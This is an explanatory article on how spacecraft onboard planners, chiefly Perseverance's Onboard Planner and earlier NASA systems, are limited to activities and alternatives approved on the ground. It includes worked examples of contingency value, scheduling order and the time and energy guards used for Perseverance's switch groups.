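# Limiting onboard spacecraft planners to options approved on the ground

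## Why spacecraft are given approved options instead of a free choice

An onboard planner is software on a spacecraft that schedules some of the spacecraft's work, such as when to take an image, begin a drive or switch off the main computer to save power. Operators on Earth usually write a set of activities in advance, attach limits to them, and let the planner choose only from that set. An approved option is anything people have cleared in this way, whether an activity, a version of an activity, a target to observe or a response to an event.

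Much of the practical experience with onboard planners comes from two NASA missions. The Perseverance rover, on Mars since February 2021, has used a scheduling program called the Onboard Planner in regular operations since October 2023. Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite in Earth orbit, ran planning software for more than a dozen years under the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed both planners, and most of the published evidence about them comes from JPL's own engineers.

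### Working out of contact

A Mars rover spends most of its time out of touch with the people who run it. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes the routine for the Curiosity rover. The team sends commands in one window in the Martian morning. Orbiters relay data back in three to five passes over the rest of the sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The afternoon's data often reach Earth too late for the team's next shift, so the rover starts the following morning without new commands. The team then has to restrict what the rover does, because a drive would take it away from the location the next plan assumes. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) reports that these restricted sols made up 41 percent of Curiosity's mission.

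No one can say exactly how long a rover's work will take. The time a camera needs to set its exposure, focus and compress the picture varies with the scene. Drives take longer when the wheels slip. Motors and electronics must be warm before the rover can safely use them, and the warm-up time depends on the weather. The computer draws power for as long as it stays on, so an error in the predicted time also causes an error in the predicted energy use.

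Mistakes can be permanent, since nobody can go and repair the machine. Curiosity's team kept the battery above 40 percent of capacity to avoid damaging it, and chose more cautious routes after sharp rocks began to wear through the wheels. Every plan went through a series of reviews, ending in a meeting to approve the commands for transmission. A normal planning shift lasted about ten hours during the campaigns that Gaines and colleagues studied. Perseverance has roughly 800 flight rules, which are standing restrictions on how operators may command the vehicle, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). Around the time of landing, software could check only about 60 of them. The first of the paper's three rules for running the mission is "don't break the spacecraft", and the second is to avoid sending it into safe mode, the protective state in which ordinary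 work stops.

A spacecraft's onboard software has current readings of battery, temperature and progress hours before anyone on Earth can see them. People on Earth know what the scientists want and which commands are safe to send. Approved options draw on both kinds of knowledge. People make the decisions that need judgment and review when they approve the options, and the planner then chooses among them using the latest readings.

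Mission managers have let onboard software make some decisions but not others. Hazelrig and colleagues recount that in 2007 engineers proposed two programs for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. AEGIS would pick rocks for an instrument to observe, and CASPER, the planner already flying on EO-1, would schedule the rover's activities. The mission approved AEGIS and rejected CASPER. Curiosity's designers later evaluated an onboard scheduler and also left it out. The slides give no reasons, but a poor schedule can disrupt a rover's whole day, whereas a poor choice by AEGIS wastes an observation.

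### The master sequence

Before the Onboard Planner, every Mars rover mission ran each day from a master sequence. This is a list of commands that wakes the rover, shuts it down, and starts each block of work at a time set by people on Earth. Each block has its own sequence, called a submaster, which starts the sequences for individual activities.

Curiosity's Sol 780 was a typical driving day. The uplink window closed at 10:00 local time, and the master sequence for that sol ran until 10:00 the next morning. The rover began with engineering housekeeping while heaters warmed its camera mast. It then studied nearby targets with the ChemCam laser instrument and the Mastcam color cameras. After that, it drove, took images of its new surroundings, and sent them home during a relay pass for the next day's planning.

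Nearly every block also included margin and cleanup. Margin was spare time in case an activity ran long. Cleanup was a set of commands, with time set aside for them, that stopped anything still running and returned the instruments to a known state. If the activities finished early, the master sequence still waited through the margin, ran the cleanup commands and started the next block at its scheduled time.

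In a fixed plan, an overrun can cancel the next activity and whatever depends on it, and the ground team must then work out where the plan stopped and what to do from there. Operators therefore chose durations long enough that this happened in fewer than one plan in a hundred, according to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022). The long durations left the rover with idle time, but they also meant the team knew before transmission almost exactly what the rover would do and in what order.

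### How early Curiosity's activities finished

JPL's papers give several figures for this idle time, which do not all measure the same thing. All of them are based on data from the 2016 productivity study, which compared plans with telemetry over a total of 67 sols in three of Curiosity's science campaigns.

The 2022 paper on Perseverance's planner reports that submaster sequences, which it treats as a reasonable proxy for activities, ended "more than 20%" early on average. *Analyzing the effectiveness of rescheduling and Flexible Execution methods to address uncertainty* (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2021) gives 28 percent, defined as the average amount by which an activity's executed duration fell short of its predicted duration. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) repeats the 28 percent and attributes it to the same study. The supplement to *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary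 Rover* (Chi, Chien and colleagues, 2018) gives 32 percent, but this is the average in a model fitted to Curiosity data, not a direct count. To get realistic durations for simulations, Chi, Chien and colleagues divided each submaster's actual duration by its predicted one, fitted a regression line to the ratios and drew random values around that line. The "about 30 percent" that also circulates could be a rounding of either 28 or 32.

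The 2016 report shows a much smaller shortfall for plans covering a single sol, with 635 minutes of computer-on time predicted and 611 used, a difference of less than 4 percent. But this total includes idle time. A master sequence keeps the computer running until its scheduled shutdown, so minutes saved on an activity mostly become idle minutes and stay in the total. The report's judgment that predictions of activity length were "fairly good" is more puzzling. It attributes most of the wasted time to margin and cleanup that the rover never needed. This would fit with a shortfall of 20 or 28 percent if the predicted length of a submaster included the margin in its block, which is plausible, since a submaster runs the whole block.

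The 28 percent describes how far sequences on one rover, in three campaigns, fell short of their predicted lengths. It does not measure how much of each sol was free or how much more science a planner could deliver. Gaines and colleagues separately estimated in 2016 how much energy and time the rover left unused. They counted every 200 watt-hours of surplus energy as one more hour of driving or observing, and every two hours of idle computer time as another. This gave 72 extra hours over the 19 sols of the first campaign, and 62 and 70 hours over the other two, which lasted 24 sols each. They acknowledge that the rule is rough, and none of the campaigns took place in winter, when heating takes more of the energy.

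Those hours were also hard to use because plans covering several sols contained less work per sol than single-sol plans. This was partly because the team ran out of time to write and check commands, and partly because scientists could not pick targets at a place they had not yet seen. Letting the rover move on when it finishes early saves energy, because it can go to sleep sooner. To use a free half hour for science, the rover also needs an activity that people have already approved. In their interviews, some of Curiosity's operators suggested letting the rover insert activities on its own when it had resources to spare.

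### Forms of approved option

In the mildest form, operators approve an activity and a window in which it may begin, and the planner picks the start time. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drive for which the ground plan allows ample time to warm the motors. On Mars, the motors reach working temperature early, so the drive starts at once. The drive also ends early, so the science observation after it starts earlier too. In one real case, an observation to film dust devils ran two hours ahead of plan, at a better time of day for catching them.

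Operators can also leave the order of activities free. If a picture of the sky and a picture of a rock do not depend on each other, either may go first. Where order matters, operators write a dependency into the plan. For example, the rover may start taking images of its new surroundings only after the drive has ended.

An optional activity runs only if time, energy and the other constraints allow, whereas the plan is meant to include a mandatory activity whatever else happens. In the drive example, the observation that scientists must have is mandatory. An extra set of images after it is optional, and the rover sleeps instead if the battery is too low. An expanding activity is similar, but people approve a limit instead of a length. For example, the rover may drive until a given time or until the battery falls to a given level.

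A switch group is a set of versions of one activity, and the planner must schedule exactly one of them. For a panorama, the versions might have ten, twenty or thirty frames. The version that uses the least resources is the nominal case, and the planner chooses a more demanding one only when enough resources are available. In *Enabling Limited Resource-Bounded Disjunction in Scheduling* (2019), Agrawal, Chi and colleagues developed ways for a very limited computer to make this choice while leaving enough resources for the remaining activities. The work was for Perseverance, but JPL said in March 2025 that it had not switched the feature on in operations and would not.

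A conditional branch is a continuation of the plan that people prepare in advance and that runs only if a stated condition holds. Curiosity used a small version of this on Sol 787, when its drivers programmed it to stop for pictures every 5.9 meters, at most twice, along a stretch of about 12 meters. The wheels slipped, so the rover never drove far enough to trigger the second stop, and the team did not get the second set of images. The rover had carried out valid commands correctly, but the drivers had left almost no allowance for slip.

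Observation requests work at a higher level. A scientist or other user requests an image of a target, such as a volcano. On EO-1, the planner then worked out the detailed activities needed to take the image, so the requester did not have to specify them.

People can also approve a rule for choosing targets instead of approving each target, as they do with AEGIS. Scientists describe in advance the kind of rock they prefer, and the software searches the rover's images for a match and points the instrument at it. AEGIS went into operation on Opportunity in 2010, on Curiosity in 2016 and on Perseverance in 2022. The alternative on the sol after a drive was to fire Curiosity's ChemCam blind, in a direction chosen before anyone knew what would be there. In the first of three campaigns, Curiosity fired blind four times, hitting rock twice, a mix of soil and grains once, and pebbles and soil once.

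### Content, conditions and combinations

When a team says it has approved something, it may mean the content of an activity, the conditions under which the activity may run, or the complete plan the planner produces. The content is the command sequences, which specify details such as which motors turn and how many pictures the camera takes. The conditions include the start window, the lowest permitted battery level and any activity that must come first. The complete plan is the set of activities that runs, with its order and timing.

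A master sequence is essentially one plan, so the team reviews and approves all of its items together. Once the spacecraft can choose among items, approving each item does not approve every combination the spacecraft could choose.

A team could review every activity in a plan, and every pair of activities, and still miss an unsafe combination. Suppose the battery is at 62 percent of capacity and must not drop below 40. The plan contains a mandatory drive that uses 12 percentage points, an optional set of images that uses 8 and an optional arm measurement that uses 9. Any one or two of these would keep the battery above the limit. Even the drive and the arm measurement, the pair that uses the most, would leave 41 percent. All three together would leave 33 percent, which breaks the rule.

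An onboard check helps by rejecting any activity that would take the battery below 40 percent, but the outcome then depends on which activities go first. If the two optional ones run early, the battery is at 45 percent when the drive is due, and the planner has to reject the drive. This protects the battery, but the rover misses the main purpose of its day. To prevent that, the planner must reserve energy for mandatory activities before it schedules optional ones. In a switch group, a guard enforces this reserve. A guard is a limit computed in advance that blocks a version of an activity that needs more time or energy unless enough remains for the mandatory activities.

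Energy limits are fairly easy to check because energy use adds up, so a single running total can replace separate checks of many combinations of activities. Other conflicts need their own rules. Driving and taking pictures both require the camera mast, so the rover cannot do them at the same time, even with a full battery. To prevent such conflicts, each activity in Perseverance's plans reserves the equipment it needs.

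Some combinations are safe for the vehicle but still spoil the mission's work. For example, a drive might slip until after the last relay pass whose data will reach the planners before their next shift. The drive is safe and the battery has enough charge for it, but the team would then choose its next targets from pictures of a place the rover has already left. This is one reason Perseverance's operators keep the broad outcome of a sol fixed. Hazelrig and colleagues say they do not allow "branching sol outcomes", meaning that the team should never plan for a rover that has driven and then discover that it has drilled instead.

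People also have trouble foreseeing conflicts between activities that are each reasonable on their own. During Curiosity's first campaign in the study, human planners found that their work at the site conflicted unexpectedly with high-priority observations of a comet passing close to Mars, and they had to put off campaign objectives on 3 of the 19 sols. They caught the conflict before sending the plan. An onboard planner will avoid only the conflicts that someone has given it as constraints.

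On Perseverance, people approve the content of every activity and the conditions for running it. The Onboard Planner then sets start times, schedules sleep and heating, and adds optional activities when resources allow. The ground team simulates the most likely course of the sol rather than reviewing every possible schedule, and relies on the plan's constraints and other protections on the ground and in flight to cover the other possibilities.

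On EO-1, people left more of the detail to the software. They supplied the targets and the rules for operating the satellite, and CASPER built the detailed plan and repaired it when goals or conditions changed. People mainly approved the requests and the rules from which the software assembled its activities, so operators could know that an image was acceptable without seeing the exact plan that would produce it.

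## Deciding which alternatives are worth preparing

Before a spacecraft can use an approved option, someone has to write the commands, set the conditions for running them, check them alongside the rest of the plan and send them. Each option also makes the plan harder to follow. Meuleau and Smith, in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, point out that scientists and operators must be able to understand and change a rover's plan, that engineers have little time to simulate it, and that the rover has limited storage and bandwidth. A team can therefore prepare only a few alternatives.

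To choose which alternatives to prepare, the team can start from the plan it would send anyway and look for points where that plan is likely to fail or leave time or energy unused. For each point, the team thinks of an alternative and estimates how often the spacecraft would choose it and how much the mission would gain. The team prepares the most valuable alternative, then repeats the process with the enlarged plan until the next alternative isn't worth the effort of preparing.

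### Weighing gain against cost

The expected-value test for a single alternative is:

net gain = p × g − c

Here p is the chance that the spacecraft will choose the alternative, g is the extra value when it does, compared with what it would otherwise have done, and c is the cost of preparing the alternative.

Suppose a rover team considers preparing a set of extra images for sols when a drive finishes early. The images would add 10 units of value, the rover has a 0.3 chance of choosing them, and preparing them takes effort equivalent to 2 units. The expected value is 3 units, so the net gain is 1. The team also considers an arm measurement for sols when the drive ends beside bare rock. It would add the same value and take the same effort to prepare, but the rover has only a 0.1 chance of choosing it. Its expected value is 1 unit, for a net loss of 1. With these values and this effort, an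 alternative breaks even at a 0.2 chance of being chosen.

Reuse can change whether an alternative is worth preparing. If the team prepares the images once and sends the same commands on five sols, the expected return is 15 units and the preparation effort is still 2, so the net gain is 13. Even the arm measurement would gain 3 units over five sols.

This calculation assumes that every sol offers the same chance and the same value, and that the team never has to repeat any work. A chance of 0.3 estimated on firm ground will be too high once the rover reaches sand and its drives stop finishing early. New targets need new pointing commands, and a fifth set of similar images may be worth less than the first. Even unchanged commands may need checking again because the activities around them have changed. If 1 of the 2 units of work goes to checks that the team must repeat every sol, five sols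 take 6 units and the net gain falls to 9. If the team must redo all the work every sol, the net gain falls to 5.

Alternatives can also compete with each other. If the images and the arm measurement need the same spare half hour, preparing one lowers the chance that the rover will choose the other. The team should therefore recalculate the gains after each addition instead of adding up gains calculated separately.

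The test also requires a team to measure an alternative's value and the work of preparing it in the same units, but there is no obvious way to compare the value of a picture with an hour of an engineer's time. A team that can't make this comparison can still rank alternatives by expected gain per hour of preparation and work down the list until it runs out of time. It may also design and study an alternative and then decide against using it, as JPL did with Perseverance's switch groups.

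### Just-in-Case Scheduling

In *Just-In-Case Scheduling*, Drummond, Bresina and Swanson (1994) automated part of this procedure for a telescope that ran all night without an operator. Astronomers submitted observation requests, each with a window of typically one to eight hours. A scheduler put the requests in order and gave each one a narrower interval in which it could begin. If the telescope finished an observation outside the next one's interval, the schedule broke and the telescope had to wait for a new schedule.

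The telescope had to search for each star and center it before taking a reading, and the search time depended on the clarity of the sky and on how accurately the telescope was already pointing. Small errors in the predicted times added up over the night. Allowing for the longest likely duration would have prevented breaks, but the telescope would then have wasted time waiting, much as Curiosity did with its margins. Just-in-Case Scheduling uses the time before dark to prepare alternatives for the likeliest breaks. It works as follows:

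1. Take the average duration of each observation, and its standard deviation, from the telescope's records.
2. Work forward through the schedule to find the range of times at which each observation could finish. The earliest finish is the earliest start plus the average duration, minus one standard deviation. The latest finish is the latest start plus the average duration, plus one standard deviation. For example, an observation that starts at time 9, with an average duration of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, finishes between 17 and 21.
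3. Calculate the chance of a break before each observation. This is the chance that the schedule gets that far, multiplied by the share of the previous finishing range that falls outside the permitted interval. If the next observation had to begin between 17 and 20, a quarter of the range from 17 to 21 would be too late, giving a 0.25 chance of a break.
4. Pick the likeliest break and split it into two cases. If the telescope is on time, it continues with the original schedule. For the late case, the ordinary scheduler produces an alternative for the rest of the night.
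5. Add the alternative to the schedule and repeat the process, since the alternative can break too.

The scheduler needed about a minute to produce a good schedule. If the telescope stopped taking requests an hour before twilight, the software would have time to consider about fifty possible breaks.

Drummond and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on real observation requests and on durations recorded at the Fairborn Observatory in Arizona. The original schedule had 116 observations. They ran it 1,000 times, let the software cover one possible break, ran the new schedule another 1,000 times, and repeated this process until the software had covered thirty breaks.

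The original schedule had a 0.4 chance of breaking 14 percent of the way through the night and a 0.4 chance of reaching the end. Covering one break removed the early failure, but the alternative could itself break 25 percent of the way through. With ten breaks covered, the schedule ran through 96 percent of the night on average. Later additions helped much less, although each still made the schedule longer.

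The method did well partly because the telescope was predictable, with the standard deviation of an observation's duration only about 2.5 percent of its average. When Drummond and colleagues increased this variation in a second experiment, schedules broke earlier. They concluded that the method works best when the original schedule has a real chance of failing, when a few breaks account for most of that chance, and when the alternatives are no more likely to break than the original. A rover's day probably fits these conditions less well, since Curiosity's sequences often ended far from their predicted times.

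The experiment measured how long the schedule lasted, not the value of the observations. It also left out clouds and wind, which could make it impossible to center a star. In those cases, the telescope still had to make a new schedule during the night.

### The Contingent Rover Language

Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center, where Drummond and colleagues worked, later adapted the method for Mars rovers. *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (Bresina, Dearden and colleagues) gives three reasons not to rely on a rover making a new plan whenever the old one fails: rovers have slow computers, people must approve risky actions in advance, and a rover may have to warm up backup equipment before it is clear whether the equipment will be used. The paper cites an estimate that the 1997 Mars Pathfinder rover was idle for between 40 and 75 percent of its time because of plan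 failure. *Incremental Contingency Planning* (Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues, 2003) gives no percentage and attributes the idle time to overcautious plans as well as failed ones.

The Contingent Rover Language let people send a rover several possible courses of action in one plan. *Increased Flexibility and Robustness of Mars Rovers*, by Bresina, Golden and colleagues, describes a plan with a main sequence and conditional branches at particular points. The plan could also include a library of "alternate plans", which the rover could start at any point if their conditions held. An alternate plan could either replace the rest of the current plan or run before it. People could set conditions for starting an activity, continuing it and judging whether it had worked. The language had no loops, partly to make plans easier to check. If several courses of action were permitted, the rover's software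 chose the one with the highest expected value.

The Ames team tried the language in February 1999 with Marsokhod, a six-wheeled rover on a Russian chassis, at a dry lake bed in California's Mojave Desert. About seventy people took part in the test, which simulated a Mars mission. If the rover lost the target it was driving toward, it would photograph its surroundings so that operators could work out where it was. If a wheel failed, it would photograph the wheel. On some drives, it would take extra pictures at each turn if it had enough time and data storage.

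The ground software could also add branches automatically, using an extended form of Just-in-Case Scheduling that accounted for energy and data storage as well as time. It compared possible branch points by expected value instead of only finding the most likely failure, and it could insert preparatory steps before the rover had to choose a branch.

The team made little use of this feature. Scientists supplied a fixed list of tasks for each simulated sol, so the software had no spare tasks to build useful alternatives from. Its model also covered only failures caused by a shortage of time or resources. Most of the failures in the desert had other causes, such as losing sight of a target or unusual motor currents. Bresina and colleagues believed the software could have prepared useful alternatives for these too, if its model had included them.

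The team relied much more on software that expanded a scientist's request into detailed commands, sometimes hundreds of them. Some of these expansions included checks and branches for common faults. People could prepare such a branch once and reuse it whenever the same kind of task came up.

In *Robustness via run-time adaptation of contingent plans*, Bresina and Washington proposed taking reuse further with a library of alternate plans. In their example, a rover tries to place a spectrometer on a rock with its arm. If repeated attempts fail, it uses a spectrometer on its mast, and if it has too little energy for that, it takes pictures. The same backup could be used wherever in the plan the arm failed, so nobody would need to write a separate branch for each attempt. People would check each alternate plan on the ground, but the rover would also have to check for conflicts when it combined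 one with the current plan. The proposal was work in progress, so it does not show how much preparation a library would save.

A team can also reduce the need for an alternative by making the failure it would handle less common. *Mission planning and target tracking for autonomous instrument placement* (Pedersen, Smith and colleagues, 2005) describes a later project with the K9 rover that combined planning software with a target-tracking system. The complete system could place instruments on several rocks within 10 meters during one command cycle.

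### Choosing branches by value

The point where a plan is most likely to fail can be a poor place for a branch. Dearden and colleagues give the example of a rover with 20 units of energy and two activities that each use between 5 and 15. The plan is most likely to fail during or after the second activity, but by then the rover has no energy left for an alternative. A useful branch has to come earlier, while the rover still has enough energy to do something else.

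The best place for a branch can also change with the time of day. In a worked example by Bresina, Dearden and colleagues, a rover approaches a target, digs, backs up and takes spectral images worth 100 units, which it must start taking before about 14:00. If the plan starts at 13:45, it earns 32 units on average, but nothing in the worst case. A safer plan replaces the spectral images with an ordinary high-resolution picture and always earns 10.

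A branch could let the rover try for the spectral images and take the ordinary picture if that attempt runs late. Trying for the spectral images earns either 100 units or nothing, so an average of 32 means it succeeds 32% of the time. The picture is worth 10 units and can help only in the other 68% of cases, so the branch adds at most 6.8 units. Preparing it would make sense only if the effort, measured in the same units, came to less than that.

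If the plan starts early enough, the rover's best option is to wait until late in the plan to choose, because it can then better judge whether it will get the spectral images. For a short range of later start times, it is better to give up the original target at once and search for other rocks. If the plan starts later still, the ordinary picture is the best alternative. A change in start time may therefore leave a branch with little value, even if its commands still work.

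Dearden and colleagues developed incremental contingency planning to find the branches that add the most value. Their method first builds a "seed" plan, in which every activity uses its expected time and energy. It then simulates the plan many times to estimate what resources the rover might have at each possible branch point. At each point, it compares the value of continuing with the estimated value of the best alternative:

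$$\text{Gain} = \int_0^\infty P(r)\,\max\{0,\;V_b(r)-V_m(r)\}\,dr$$

In this formula, r is the amount of a resource such as energy, and P(r) is its probability distribution at the branch point. V_b(r) is the value of taking the branch with that amount, and V_m(r) is the value of continuing with the main plan. The method counts a gain only for amounts at which the branch is better, and those amounts also become the condition for taking it. It then picks the branch point with the largest gain, builds the branch and repeats.

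In one of the paper's examples, the rover's main goal is worth 5 units and requires at least 25 amp-hours of energy at the start. A smaller goal is worth 1 unit and requires only 6 amp-hours. The rover should therefore branch to the smaller goal when it has at least 6 amp-hours but less than 25. If the chance of this were 0.3, a figure invented here, the branch would add 0.3 units to the plan's expected value.

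Building and comparing every possible branch would take too long, so the software estimates their values first. It works backward from each goal to find how much energy the rover would need. These estimates assume that every activity uses exactly its expected amount, and they ignore some conflicts between activities. The software also adds one branch at a time, so it can miss a better combination of branches. Dearden and colleagues were still implementing the method when they described it, and they reported no results from a rover.

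The formula leaves out the effort of preparing a branch, so a branch with a small positive gain can look worthwhile even when it would take hours to check. One remedy is to limit the number of branches. Meuleau and Smith's method finds the best plan with at most a given number of decision points by treating "observe and branch" as an action the plan may use only that many times. The software first finds the best plan without branches, then uses that result to find the best plan with one branch, and so on.

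With this method, a team can also decide when to stop adding decision points by comparing the best plan under each limit with the best plan under the next. If another decision point adds 1 unit of value but preparing it takes effort valued at 2 units, the team should leave it out. Sometimes the best plan leaves a permitted decision point unused. Meuleau and Smith tested the method only on simple problems, and they note that planning with a limited number of branches is computationally hard.

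A recent NASA system follows a similar procedure for an entire mission. *SHERPA* (Balaban, Booth and colleagues, 2025) describes software for planning the work of VIPER, a lunar rover that people will drive from Earth. The software makes a baseline plan, identifies the points where the mission is most at risk, and prepares alternatives for the most probable problems. Planners can change the conditions for leaving the baseline plan. They then test the result in simulations with varying speeds, activity durations and power use, and with events such as lost communications.

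The same team is developing a different approach for small, well-defined systems. The software calculates the best action for every expected state and stores the results in a table, which engineers can check before launch. This can work when the number of possible states is limited, as it may be for a single instrument. Bresina and Washington thought that a plan covering every event in a rover's day would be too large to build, check or send.

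### Wrong estimates and unreliable conditions

A team can easily waste effort on alternatives that the spacecraft will rarely use, especially after an unusual failure, when everyone remembers the problem but nobody knows how often it will recur. But an alternative can be worth preparing even if it is unlikely to be needed. Pathfinder carried commands for use if it lost contact with Earth, or if the lander and rover lost contact with each other. These losses may be unlikely, but the commands can save much of the mission, and the team can prepare them once and keep them on board.

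Small samples make probabilities hard to judge. Suppose the extra images from the invented example would have been useful on three of the last ten sols. The estimated chance is then 0.3, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.65. That interval includes the break-even chance of 0.2, so ten sols are too few to show whether the images are worth preparing for a single use. If the true chance is 0.15, the team loses an average of half a unit each time it prepares them. The evidence is weaker if those ten sols were on different terrain.

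A good alternative can also lose value if the rover cannot reliably tell when to use it. Suppose the extra images are the right choice on 30 percent of sols, but the rover recognizes only 80 percent of those occasions. On the other 70 percent of sols, it wrongly chooses the images one time in ten and loses an activity worth 10 units. Correct choices add an average of 2.4 units per sol, and mistakes take away 0.7. After subtracting 2 units for preparation, the expected result is a loss of 0.3 units, compared with a gain of 1 if the rover always chose correctly.

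The Marsokhod team found such conditions hard to write. A prolonged high motor current can mean a wheel has stalled, but the normal current depends on whether the rover is turning, climbing or crossing rocks. A fixed threshold may therefore trigger a response on a healthy rover or miss a real fault. If a sensor indicates that a wheel has stopped turning, either the motor or the sensor may have failed, and the rover needs other measurements to determine which. Incremental contingency planning did not solve this problem, since it assumed that the rover could measure its state accurately and without using resources.

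How accurately a condition must be measured depends on what happens near its threshold. If two courses of action have almost the same value there, a small measurement error matters little. Near a deadline or a minimum energy level, the same error can cause the spacecraft to miss an entire activity. The photo stop that Curiosity missed on Sol 787 had a threshold of this kind.

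## Choosing between versions of an activity: Perseverance's switch groups

JPL designed switch groups for Perseverance and tested them in simulations, but *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists them among the features the mission does not use in operations. The designers had to find a way for a very simple scheduler to choose a larger version of an activity without using time or energy that mandatory activities would need later.

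In their 2019 paper on switch groups, Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a mosaic, a large picture assembled from smaller frames. The 1x4 version takes 100 seconds, the 2x4 takes 200 and the 4x4 takes 400. Scientists would usually prefer the largest, but it also uses the most energy and produces the most data.

*Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) describes an earlier, looser design called "single selection groups", in which the planner could schedule one activity from a group or none. With a switch group, the rover has to take at least the 1x4 mosaic, and the planner decides only whether the rover has the resources for a larger one.

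### How the scheduler builds a schedule

Perseverance's scheduler considers activities one at a time, in an order of priority set on the ground. For each activity, it does the following:

1. Start with the windows in which operators allow the activity to begin.
2. Forecast the battery charge, peak power, equipment use and other resources over the sol, given the activities already on the schedule. Rule out any start time at which the new activity would break a limit.
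3. If any start times remain, place the activity at the earliest one, or at the one closest to a preferred time if operators have given one. Otherwise, leave the activity out of this schedule.
4. Update the forecasts and go on to the next activity.

Once the scheduler places an activity, it does not move or remove that activity for the rest of the run, so it can miss a schedule that would have worked. Rabideau and Benowitz give the example of activities A and B, which cannot run at the same time. A can start whenever the rover is free, but B must start at time 0. If A has the higher priority, the scheduler places it at time 0 and then cannot place B. Both would have fit if A had started after B.

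Operators can solve this particular problem by giving B the higher priority. They also have to give each activity a higher priority than anything that depends on it, because the scheduler cannot place an activity before the one it depends on. Much of the work of finding a good schedule therefore moves to the ground, where people have faster computers and more time. *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) describes using, for this reason, a ground tool to find a good order.

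A more thorough scheduler could go back, move A and try again, but this search takes computing time. Perseverance's processor runs at 133 megahertz, and the scheduler shares it with about 90 other tasks. Even without this search, the worst-case running time that Rabideau and Benowitz calculated for their prototype grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling that number could make a run take eight times as long.

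However, the scheduler runs again later in the sol if an activity ends much earlier or later than predicted. It uses the latest readings and can find new times for all activities except those that have started or are about to start.

This order protects mandatory activities from optional ones, which all have lower priority and get only what is left after the scheduler has placed the mandatory activities. A switch group does not have this protection, because the scheduler has to choose a version of the mosaic when it reaches the mosaic, and it may not yet have placed some of the other mandatory activities.

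Suppose the mosaic can start at 600 seconds. A mandatory picture of the sky has a lower priority, needs the same camera and must start between 700 and 900 seconds. If the scheduler tries the largest mosaic first, it will schedule that version from 600 to 1,000 seconds. When it then considers the sky picture, the camera is busy at all the permitted start times, so the scheduler leaves the picture out. With the 200-second mosaic, the camera would have been free at 800 seconds and the rover could have done both.

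Agrawal and colleagues give two reasons not to choose the mosaic last, after placing all the other mandatory activities. The scheduler avoids gaps best when it fills the sol roughly from start to finish, and it cannot place an activity that depends on the mosaic until it has placed the mosaic. Agrawal and colleagues instead developed two guards, which reserve resources for mandatory work in advance, and a method that runs the scheduler several times with different versions.

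### Reserving time

Both guards reserve time in the same way. Before sending the plan, software on the ground builds a nominal schedule, which includes only the smallest version of the mosaic and assumes that every activity takes exactly its predicted time. The software records when the nominal mosaic ends and requires any larger version to end by then too. The latest permitted start for a larger version is:

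$$T_{\text{latest start}} = T_{\text{nominal end}} - d$$

Here d is the duration of the larger version. Suppose a 600-second activity starts at time 0 and the mosaic follows it. The nominal mosaic runs from 600 to 700 seconds, so the 200-second version must start by 500 and the 400-second version by 300.

If the earlier activity takes its full 600 seconds, the rover can take only the nominal mosaic. If it ends at 480 seconds, the rover can take the 200-second version and finish at about 680, slightly before the nominal mosaic would have ended. The 400-second version would fit only if the earlier activity finished in half its predicted time.

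The rover also needs a few seconds to choose. Scheduling runs took six seconds on average in the Onboard Planner's first year of use (Gaines 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*), so an activity that ended at 499 seconds would probably be too late for the 200-second mosaic, even though the guard's limit is 500.

A larger mosaic has to end by the time the nominal one would have, so it takes no planned time from later activities. But the rule doesn't account for free time after the mosaic. If the rover had nothing else to do until 2,000 seconds, the guard would still block it from starting the 400-second version at 600 seconds, even though that version would finish 1,000 seconds before the next activity.

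Agrawal and colleagues found the rule too restrictive and tried a looser one. When building the nominal schedule, the software places the smallest mosaic as late as its start window allows instead of as early as possible. If the mosaic can start as late as 1,500 seconds, the nominal version ends at 1,600, so the 400-second version can start as late as 1,200.

The looser rule can take time from mandatory work. Suppose the rover must start a picture of the sky between 1,500 and 1,550 seconds, using the mosaic's camera. A nominal mosaic at 600 seconds would not interfere, but one that runs from 1,500 to 1,600 would occupy the camera for the whole window and could prevent the sky picture. The later limit of 1,600 seconds therefore no longer protects all the mandatory activities.

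### Reserving energy

A plan must never let the battery's charge fall below a minimum, and the charge must be above a separate minimum at handover, when the next plan takes over. The plan must also keep the charge from exceeding a maximum, because charging beyond it harms the battery's long-term performance. The rover may have to stay awake just to avoid going over the maximum.

The two guards reserve energy in different ways. The Fixed Point guard checks the forecast battery level only at the time the nominal mosaic should end. If the nominal schedule has the battery at 60 percent then, the guard allows a larger mosaic only if the forecast for that time is still at least 60 percent. This is meant to leave enough charge for the mandatory activities that follow.

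A separate check protects the next plan. The ground software calculates how much energy the nominal schedule leaves over at handover, beyond the required minimum. The extra energy for a larger version must not exceed that amount:

$$d_i e_i - d_1 e_1 \leq E_{\text{left over}}$$

In this formula, d is a version's duration and e is the power it uses. The subscript i stands for the larger version and 1 for the nominal one. The 2019 paper prints the inequality reversed, but its text makes clear that the extra energy must not exceed the leftover energy.

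If the mosaic uses 100 watts, a figure assumed here, the nominal version needs about 2.8 watt-hours. The 200-second version needs 5.6, or 2.8 more than the nominal one, and the 400-second version needs 11.1, or 8.3 more. With 5 watt-hours left over, the rover has enough energy for the 200-second version but not the 400-second one. The inequality as printed would block the 200-second version and allow the 400-second one.

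If a plan has more than one switch group, the software subtracts the extra energy each time it chooses a larger version. In this example, the 200-second mosaic leaves 2.2 of the 5 watt-hours. A second group with the same versions would then get only the nominal version, because the next larger one needs 2.8 extra watt-hours.

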